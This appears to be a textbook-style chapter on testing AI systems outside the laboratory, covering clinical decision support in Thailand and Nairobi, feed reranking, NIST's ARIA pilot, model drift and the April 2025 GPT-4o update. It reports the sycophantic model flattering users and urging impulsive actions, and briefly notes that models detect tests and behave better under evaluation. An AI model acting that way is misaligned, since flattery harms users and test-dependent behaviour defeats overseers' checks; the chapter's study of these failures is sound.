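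The software's accuracy held up well. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger study by the ophthalmologist Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, covered 7,651 patients in Thailand's screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and found the system 94.7% accurate for retinopathy that threatens sight. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but this figure combines people with eye disease, poor vision or images the software couldn't grade. Readers can't work out from the accuracy or the referral rate how many healthy people made a wasted journey.

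### Correct advice that clinicians ignored

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, also found that a tool can give good answers without helping much. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their notes for possible mistakes. The main value is patient safety, but Penda also wanted to preserve clinicians' autonomy, so the tool only advises clinicians, who make the decisions.

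*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first version of the tool, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice that they could have acted on.

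The audit was probably also too reassuring about safety. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues report that trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Penda's team found none in the 99 cases it could score. If the rate had been the same in those cases, the probability of that result would have been about one in 3,000. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the two groups of reviewers may have had different standards for what counts as harmful. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the encounters, so ignoring the tool may have protected some patients from its mistakes.

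The second version, launched in January 2025, runs in the background and shows its advice as a traffic light. Green means no concerns. Yellow is a warning that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

Tests before the launch uncovered several problems, including that acknowledging a red alert could trigger another check of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Penda had also considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change the plan. Penda therefore made the tool check each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on from it.

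These tests didn't reveal how slow the tool would be when many clinicians used it at once. Penda's staff discovered this by sitting with clinicians at every clinic, and engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Slow advice is a safety problem because it may come after the clinician has sent the patient away. As in Thailand, a laboratory test of one case at a time would have missed the delay.

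### What changed when managers promoted the tool

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, with 57 clinicians using the tool and 49 working without it. The tool ran silently for the 49, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

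In the first month, clinicians received training but little encouragement. At the start, about 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red alert unresolved. Clinicians who could see the alerts were barely more likely to fix the problem than those who couldn't. In March, Penda began an active rollout in which respected colleagues coached the clinicians, managers praised those who used the tool well, and each clinician learned how their own share of unresolved red alerts compared with others'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

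| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction from March (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues regard these results as evidence that active rollout matters. That seems likely, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. During the first month Penda was also speeding up the software and rewriting its instructions, and red alerts were not always visible. Any of these could explain part of the improvement, and the intervals for the two periods overlap.

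The reductions are relative, so they don't show how common errors remained. From March, clinicians with the tool made about seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. Combined with the 12.7% reduction, this implies a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. When two of the physicians rated the same visit, their agreement about treatment errors was only modestly better than chance (0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

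Another weakness of the ratings is that the physicians judged care from the clinicians' notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in history-taking could therefore come from clinicians writing down questions they would have asked anyway. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

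The rollout shows why autonomy is hard to test. Clinicians kept the final decision throughout, so a check of the software's settings would give the same result in January and April. But a clinician who knows that managers are tracking unresolved alerts has a reason to give in to a wrong one. The physicians found no meaningful treatment error in 32% of visits where the tool's last verdict on treatment was red. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the fewest unresolved alerts had none, and some of them may have followed bad advice to get there. Penda could learn more about autonomy by measuring how often clinicians reject alerts that independent physicians consider wrong.

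The study also shows how serious the ethical problem with silent running can be. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without the tool. AI Consult had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination, but nobody treating the patient could see them. An infant in the group with the tool also died, early in the first month, and Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the tool's advice to give oxygen. These two deaths are too few to show whether the tool saves lives.

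### Better treatment plans, same recovery

A randomised trial at Penda soon afterwards tested whether fewer errors meant healthier patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

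Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others.

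The trial found no significant benefit but didn't rule out a small one. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. If this applied to all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool could do anything from preventing about 5,200 failures a year to causing 400.

Yet the tool did improve the clinicians' recorded decisions. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. The most obvious explanation for the difference between decisions and outcomes is that about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so most of the better plans couldn't improve this outcome. In the values hierarchy, a sound treatment plan is a norm that serves health, and here the link between them was weak over two weeks.

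An average failure rate can hide rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One such case among thousands of coughs and fevers would hardly change the failure rate, despite its importance to the child. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

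The trial also bears on autonomy, because clinicians received no extra incentives to follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged that their decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians may have had reasons that they didn't write down, but the number is large enough to suggest that preserving their autonomy made some patients' care worse.

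The two studies found different effects on visit length. In the first, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 20 patients a day, that would add more than an hour of work and make patients wait longer to be seen. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Of the 826 patients surveyed in the trial, 95% thought their visit was the right length, but the survey couldn't include anyone who gave up and left the queue.

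### From a democratic value to a changed feed

Research on social media feeds followed one value, democracy, from its definition to a laboratory test and then into everyday use. It focused on the willingness of political opponents to tolerate one another. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2024), Jia, Lam and colleagues began with what political scientists call anti-democratic attitudes, which have eight components, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. The researchers turned social scientists' existing definitions and survey questions into instructions for a language model, which could then score how strongly a post promoted such attitudes.

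The researchers tested this in three steps. First, people scored the posts by hand, and 1,380 American partisans looked at feeds that ranked the posts in different ways. Moving the worst posts down the feed reduced hostility towards the other party by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Second, the language model scored the same posts, and its scores agreed well with the human scores (a correlation of 0.75). Third, the researchers repeated the experiment with the model's scores and 558 new participants, and the effect was about the same size. But the participants saw a feed the researchers had assembled, with no friends in it and no reason to return the next day.

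*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025), published in *Science*, reports a field test of the method. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. The extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more, with comparison groups for each. The experiment lasted ten days and didn't need the platform's cooperation.

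Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Reducing their exposure made them more than 2 points warmer, and increasing it made them more than 2 points colder, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes. The effect may still be smaller than in the laboratory, where it was a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, 2 points would be a tenth of a standard deviation.

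The field experiment makes it much more plausible that ranking affects how people feel about their opponents in ordinary use, but it leaves open whether a whole platform should adopt the ranking. Only the participants' feeds changed, so people writing posts had no reason to behave differently. If X ranked every feed this way, some writers might become more civil, while others might learn to phrase their hostility in ways the model doesn't detect. Writers are also indirect stakeholders, who would lose readers because of how a model rated their politics. An experiment that measures only readers' attitudes can't show whether that is fair to writers. It also can't show whether people who feel 2 points warmer towards a party are more likely to respect an election result.

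In an earlier example, Wikipedia volunteers helped to shape a system that affected them. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, worked with WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who look after articles on a shared topic and often need new members. The researchers studied what the volunteers cared about, built several prototype algorithms that recommended editors to recruit, agreed with the community how to introduce the algorithms, and refined them after feedback from live use. They then evaluated whether people accepted the algorithm, how accurate it was, and how it affected the community.

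A conventional laboratory test could have measured only the algorithm's accuracy, and even that would be hard to interpret, because an algorithm that predicts who joined in the past will tend to recommend the same kinds of people again, while a project might want to reach people it had overlooked. On Wikipedia, organisers could look at the recommendations and decide whom to invite, so the researchers could learn whether a suggestion was welcome as well as whether it was a good match. This case is less demanding than one in a clinic, because an unsuitable invitation does little harm and anyone can ignore it.

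### One application, three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to compare laboratory and field results directly. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) puts each application through model testing with prepared prompts, red teaming in which people try to make it misbehave, and field testing with ordinary requests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

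Each application had one of three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious risks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that discussing television series without revealing spoilers stands in for protecting dangerous information. The meal-planning task tests whether an application serves people with different needs equally well, and the travel-planning task tests whether an application confidently states falsehoods.

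NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the seven applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier.

| | Meal planner | TV spoilers | Travel planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.39 | 3.55 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 2.80 | 4.29 | 2.36 |
| Overall score | 6.30 | 4.29 | 2.88 |

The meal planner looks risky and the TV application fairly safe in model testing, but field testing suggests the opposite. NIST warns against comparing the columns because each has a different application and task. Comparing the rows within a column also requires care because of how NIST combined the data.

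NIST used what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below using a rule the evaluators choose. For the values 1, 3, 2 and 2, for example, an average gives 2 and a maximum gives 3. In the pilot, trained annotators answered questions about each conversation, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. Judging by the published figures, NIST seems to have averaged the annotators' scores, taken the median of the testers' scores, and then averaged these two results separately for field testing and red teaming. Model testing had only annotators. The overall score is the worst of the scores for the three types of testing.

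The TV application's risk score of 4.29 came mostly from field testers rating its answers as unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, each of which scored 5.00. They gave it zero, the lowest possible risk score, for revealing spoilers. Field testing therefore did not catch the application leaking spoilers, but it may have been withholding too much, which NIST also counts as a failure.

NIST's use of the median also affected which test the overall score came from. The testers' five scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, with a median of 5.00 and an average of 3.33. If NIST had used the average, the field score would have been about 3.46, and the overall score would have come from red teaming instead.

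A fairer comparison uses only the five annotator questions that appear in both model testing and field testing. On these questions, the meal planner's risk falls from 6.30 in model testing to 2.84 in field testing, while the TV application's rises only from 2.29 to 2.88 and the travel planner's rises from 0.72 to 2.13. The meal planner's large drop probably reflects the prompts. In model testing, it had to adapt a menu of hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, a person with coeliac disease and someone who wanted the food as raw as possible. Field testers asked about meals that suited their own diets, so most of them may never have made such difficult requests. Both results are useful, because a small share of real users will have coeliac disease.

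This was also less of a field test than the one in Nairobi. The testers chatted with the applications on a test interface and followed instructions that began with "Suppose you want to". They said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they cooked it or how they felt afterwards. Schwartz and colleagues describe the conditions as "quasi-real world". Greenberg and colleagues add that, until researchers can calculate the uncertainty in the scores, measurement trees are better suited to describing applications than to comparing them. The judgements behind the scores were often difficult. In one set, annotators decided 185 times that an application had broken its rules and 445 times that it hadn't, and 111 times they couldn't tell.

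In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Other evaluators can use it to plan their own, which extends the approach beyond a single pilot.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also useful because recent language models often detect that they are being tested. Their good behaviour in a laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

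### When field results mislead

A short field test can be wrong in either direction. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it. They seemed to be learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But Agweyu and colleagues also warn that relying on such a tool for a long time could erode clinicians' skills. Seven weeks of active rollout can't show which effect is larger in the long run. Penda could find out more by hiding the alerts for a random week each year and comparing clinicians' errors that week with those they made before they had the tool.

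Novelty can make a tool look worse than it is. Clinicians judged about 13% of the AI Consult responses they rated in the first two weeks to be unhelpful, compared with 4–7% in later weeks, after Penda had improved the instructions. Novelty can also make a tool look better if people pay attention to it only while it is new. The clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved improved at first but slipped back towards the end, even though coaching continued. Researchers should therefore report weekly results as well as totals, and decide before the test whether to leave out the first weeks.

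People who take part in a field test may differ from those who don't. Piccardi and colleagues studied people who were willing to let researchers rearrange their feeds, and someone who enjoys political fights might have refused. The Thai nurses who discouraged patients from taking part may have kept out those for whom an extra journey was hardest. Missing answers can also bias results. In the first Penda study, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said after eight days that they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, but Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients in either group. If the patients it didn't reach differed by only 0.3 percentage points in the opposite direction, the apparent benefit would disappear.

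Clinicians in a comparison group can also benefit from the tool, which hides some of its effect. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that the tool had improved the notes of clinicians who didn't have it. The randomised trial began four days after the first study ended, in almost the same clinics, so some clinicians in its comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult. Both effects would make the tool look less useful than it is. But Penda already had regular audits and strong technical support, and a clinic without them might struggle to get any benefit from the tool.

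Even a field test with real patients can mislead researchers if they measure the wrong outcome. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably expected an antibiotic and were dissatisfied when they didn't get one. If Penda had measured quality by how few patients sought care elsewhere, it would have rewarded clinicians for prescribing drugs that people didn't need.

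Good field tests also take time, which is a particular problem for AI. The trial at Penda enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in a journal in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues say readers should treat its results as a benchmark for that moment, because newer models are likely to do better. Penda designed AI Consult so that its model is easy to replace. A clinic that adopts the tool because of the trial could therefore be using a model that no clinician in the trial used.

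## Why can a system that passed its tests fail them later?

Replacing the model inside a tool like Penda's AI Consult is an obvious way for old test results to go out of date. Umbrello and van de Poel had a less visible change in mind when they argued in 2021 that testing must continue after release. They worried that an AI system might alter itself by learning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

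1. A system that learns may acquire features that its designers never intended or foresaw.
2. People who inspect the system may be unable to see these features or understand how they arose.
3. The features can have unintended effects on values, and may even "disembody" values that the designers built in.
4. A system can therefore meet its requirements at first and break them later, so designers should monitor it, and redesign it if necessary, for its whole life cycle.

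"Disembody" makes most sense in terms of van de Poel's two conditions for an embodied value. Designers must have made the system to serve the value, and proper use must serve it because of that design. Learning can't affect the first condition, because it can't change what the designers did, but it can affect the second. If the tax office's fraud-detection tool kept learning after release and began to flag honest people in one group more often, it would no longer embody fairness, even though its designers had made it to be fair.

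The argument depends on when the system learns. If a neural network picks up a biased rule in training, the bias exists before release, and a good enough test could find it. Some systems keep learning in use, such as recommendation software that adjusts to every click. But in many deployed models, including most language models, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. If only continuous learning could disembody a value, the argument wouldn't apply to most chatbots.

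The conclusion still holds, because a system can change in other ways. Umbrello and van de Poel give a second reason for monitoring: any new technology enters society with uncertain effects. A test result holds for one version of a system, with particular instructions, inputs and users, and for one understanding of the value. Any of these can change after the test.

### New versions under an old name

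Developers often update a language model without changing the name that other companies' software uses to reach it. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), these updates include changes to the model's weights, its safety policies and the infrastructure that runs it. Routing errors alone have affected up to 16% of requests. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a company's compliance documents may therefore not be the one its customers are using.

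Such changes can affect values directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But some differences between two tests are only noise. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou set the June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against those of three months earlier, they found large changes on several tasks, but a single version also sometimes changed its answer when asked again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

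*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how much an update changes a system by the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. An update with a low figure can still make a system fail a test it used to pass. Suppose the tax tool processes 100,000 declarations, 10,000 of them from honest people in group B, and wrongly flags 5% of honest filers in group A and 6% in group B. An update changes the result for only 300 declarations, or 0.3%. If all 300 are new flags on honest people in group B, the rate there rises to 9%. The gap between the groups then grows from 1 percentage point to 4, which exceeds the tool's limit of 2.

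### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was out by 30 April, when the blogger Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is much more detailed. It says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI recognised that this could endanger people's mental health.

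OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. In each, it trained the model further by having it write responses, rating them with several reward signals, and making higher-rated responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

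Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training would unintentionally favour flattery.

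OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it.

| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of the tests for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off" | Some worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
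| Comparison with a small number of real users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new model | The measures didn't show sycophancy in enough detail |

OpenAI chose to trust good test results over a few experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It was already researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

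The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour, including hallucination and deception, block a launch even when the figures look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its prepared tests and user comparisons, and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations in future.

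The user comparison was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that had helped train the update. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval. The result also illustrates how what people like can differ from what they have reason to care about. Someone may enjoy hearing that quitting their job is a brilliant idea and only later wish the chatbot had disagreed. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

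The case is mixed evidence for life-cycle testing. The fault was in the model before release, and OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test of that requirement, so better testing before release might have been enough. But the previous version had been more balanced, and its record was little evidence of how the next would behave, so OpenAI needed to repeat the test with each update. Observation after release also exposed the fault within three days, after earlier checks had missed it. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which hadn't finished investigating, so its explanation of the cause is less certain than the timeline.

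### Instructions, tools and memory

Instructions alone can change how well a model respects a value. In OpenAI's Sunday-night repair, a new system prompt removed much of the harm while the weights stayed the same. Instructions could presumably also make a model respect a value less. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on a well-tested model and tells it to keep every customer happy may bring back some of the flattery that the developer had trained out.

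Giving a system new tools can make its mistakes more harmful. A chatbot that misreads a request to tidy up a folder gives useless advice, but if somebody connects the same model to the user's files, it can delete them. A test of its written answers wouldn't measure that risk.

Many chatbots now store facts about their users and add them to later conversations, which changes the system separately for each user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models with invented user profiles and found that a profile matched to the conversation made all of them agree more often when they should have disagreed. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. A relevant conversation without a profile also increased inappropriate agreement, by 1.70 to 2.55 percentage points. The experiment was a stress test, so it doesn't show how often this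 happens in ordinary use, where a stored profile may be sparse or wrong.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, but not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was bad at building profiles. OpenAI's GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic either when the researchers told it about a user. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

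A tester who opens a new account for each test could miss all of this, because a new account has no memory. The research also complicates one of the remedies OpenAI promised in its first statement, which was more personalisation so that users could control how ChatGPT behaves. Users who can choose a blunt personality may get more honest answers, but a system that works out their opinions and repeats them would make the problem worse.

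### New cases, clever users and growth

A system can also start to fail because the cases it receives change. At the children's hospital in Toronto, a change in image format alone made a model's outputs no better than guesses. An economic downturn could change the cases the tax tool receives. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 4% of honest people with one job and 14% of those with two. When the office tests it, 10% of honest filers in group A and 20% in group B have two jobs, so it wrongly flags 5% of group A's honest filers and 6% of group B's. Two years later, the shares with two jobs have risen to 12% and 40%. Although the tool treats each individual exactly as it did before, it now wrongly flags 5.2% of honest filers in group A and 8% in group B, and the gap of 2.8 points breaks the limit.

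The inputs to a chatbot can shift in the same way. OpenAI says people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. A flattering answer could do far more harm when someone asks about stopping a medicine than when they ask about a holiday plan.

Some people change their behaviour in response to the system. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that anyone who understands which inputs lead to which outputs can game it. The risk is greatest when a system relies on signs that merely accompany what it is looking for. A fraudster can't stop hiding income without giving up the fraud, but can easily change a detail on the form. Suppose a tool for detecting tax fraud flags 1,000 people who claim an exemption of over €5,000, and 300 of them are committing fraud. Accountants work out the rule, and 250 of the fraudsters they advise reduce their claims to €4,900.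 The tool now flags 750 people, and the share who are committing fraud has fallen from 30% to 7%.

A growing user base can turn a tolerable fault into a serious one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update. At that scale, a fault that affects one in 10,000 users each week affects 50,000 people.

A system's success can also lead people to use it more. Van de Poel gives the example of a device that uses less energy and is therefore cheaper to run, so people run it more and cancel out the saving. Suppose the tax office used to inspect 1,000 people a year, 400 of them honest. With the tool, only 20% of the people it inspects are honest. Because inspections are now more productive, the office decides to carry out 3,000 a year. It then inspects 600 honest people, so the burden on honest taxpayers has increased even though the tool is more accurate than the old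 method.

### When a tool learns from its own decisions

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs shape the data from which it later learns. In the tax example, Umbrello and van de Poel mention that the office may feed data on which inspections found fraud back into the algorithm. The office wants the tool to learn from experience, but these data cover only the people whom the office chose to inspect.

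Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 filers, and 10% of each group commit fraud. The office can inspect 1,000 people a year and, out of habit, inspects 400 in group A and 600 in group B. It finds 40 cases of fraud in group A and 60 in group B. A tool that learns from the number of cases found will treat group B as riskier. If it divides next year's inspections in proportion to those numbers, it will again choose 400 and 600, and the data will seem to justify the office's habit.

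The outcome is worse if the tool concentrates on the group where it has found more fraud. Suppose it divides inspections in proportion to the square of the number of cases found in each group. If s is group B's share of inspections this year, its share next year is s² / [s² + (1 − s)²].

| | Inspections in group A | Inspections in group B | Gap in the share of honest people inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
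| At release | 400 | 600 | 2.0 points |
| After one retraining | 308 | 692 | 3.8 points |
| After two | 165 | 835 | 6.7 points |
| After three | 38 | 962 | 9.2 points |

The tool just meets its limit at release and fails after the first retraining, although people in the two groups are equally honest throughout.

The office could prevent this loop by having the tool learn from the share of inspections that find fraud, which is 10% in both groups. A less obvious loop would remain. Suppose the office inspects 20 landlords and by chance finds no fraud, which has a 12% probability if one landlord in ten is cheating. The tool then rates landlords as low-risk and stops flagging them. It receives no more data about landlords, so it can't correct the error.

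If the tool had wrongly flagged many landlords instead, the office would have inspected them and the results would have corrected the error. This kind of loop therefore tends to preserve missed cases more than false alarms. That holds only if the inspectors judge everyone alike, since inspectors biased against group B would keep confirming the tool's false alarms about it. Random audits of unflagged declarations would correct the tool's failure to flag landlords, but not the inspectors' bias.

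The GPT-4o update involved a looser feedback loop. Users approved of agreeable answers, OpenAI trained the model on their approval, and the model became more agreeable. People at OpenAI decided when to retrain, so the model did not change by itself, but users' reactions still helped change it.

### How people use an agent of their own

Users can alter a system much more when it is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Most tests of agents check whether they complete a task. The researchers used VSD to find out what else mattered to people who had given agents work.

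They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They used a language model to pick out first-person accounts and identify the main value at stake in each, the part of the agent it concerned, and whether the user described the value as supported. This left 73,093 posts. The researchers used 21 values, 12 from an existing VSD list and nine they added, such as affordability and meaningful human control. Autonomy and dependability were the most common, each the main value in about 20% of posts.

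| Group of values | What it covers | Posts that describe the value as supported |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals and state while the agent works | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for what it does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | The money and resources it consumes | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether it keeps working and users can repair it | 46.9% |
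| Bounded reach | What it may access and who controls that access | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who can use it at all | 42.8% |

In four of the six groups, posts clustered around conditions that users set: what the agent may spend, what it can reach, when it must ask permission, and how to install it. Three users could have been running the same model and still had different results. One discovered that the agent was running 48 paid checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Another had a rule that "nothing sends without a human", and it worked. A third had a similar safeguard that failed because the approval requests never appeared on the screen.

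Users also kept changing these conditions. Some gave the agent more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. After a failure, people often replaced the model or moved the agent to another computer instead of giving up on it. Ma and colleagues identify five conditions that users set: the model and its host, the spending arrangement, the access, the approvals and records, and the installation. Just three options for each would produce 243 versions of the agent. A developer who tests the default version has tested only one of these, and a user may switch from that version within a week.

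Users were often dissatisfied with supervising the agent. Only 29.4% of posts about watching and managing it described the value at stake as supported, compared with 67.7% of posts about how well it did a task. The share was lowest, at 10.7%, for posts about exposure to risk, which usually concerned access the user had granted rather than actual damage. Part of this contrast comes from the categories, since people who write about a burden or a risk are usually complaining. Ma and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between rules set in advance, records read afterwards, and requests that interrupt the work. Users had little trouble with rules and records, but they objected to requests that concerned steps they had already approved or that appeared where they couldn't answer them.

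The study shows which values come up in everyday use and where users encounter them, but not how common any problem is. One person may have written many posts, and people who post about an agent on Reddit are unlikely to be typical of its users. Nobody checked the posts against what the agent had done. The researchers compared the language model's labels with human judgements on 400 posts, but they had used the same posts to develop the categories, so the labels may be less accurate on other posts. The study also misses indirect stakeholders, such as people who receive emails from an agent or whose messages it reads, unless the agent's owner mentioned them.

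### When the values change

Even if a system, its users and its inputs all stayed the same, people could come to judge it differently. VSD researchers had paid little attention to this when van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, classified value change into five types. The examples below come mostly from Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, and the last column adds a test that each change would make inadequate.

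| Type of change | Example | Test that is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a value in the design of energy technology | Whether a power station is cheap and reliable |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Research linked noise from wind turbines to health problems among people nearby | How much electricity a turbine produces |
| Priorities change | Car designers began to give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists | How well a car protects the people inside it |
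| The meaning of a value changes | Google Glass drew attention to privacy in shared spaces | What information a device collects |
| The specification of a value changes | The European Union outlawed battery cages for hens | Whether a cage meets the old minimum size |

Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display. When people tried it out on a small scale, those around them felt that it intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording. Van Der Weij and colleagues give the example of sitting at dinner with someone who is wearing the glasses. An engineer who understood privacy as control over information could have checked that the camera recorded nothing without permission, and the device could have passed. But no test of the data would have detected that the dinner guest felt watched.

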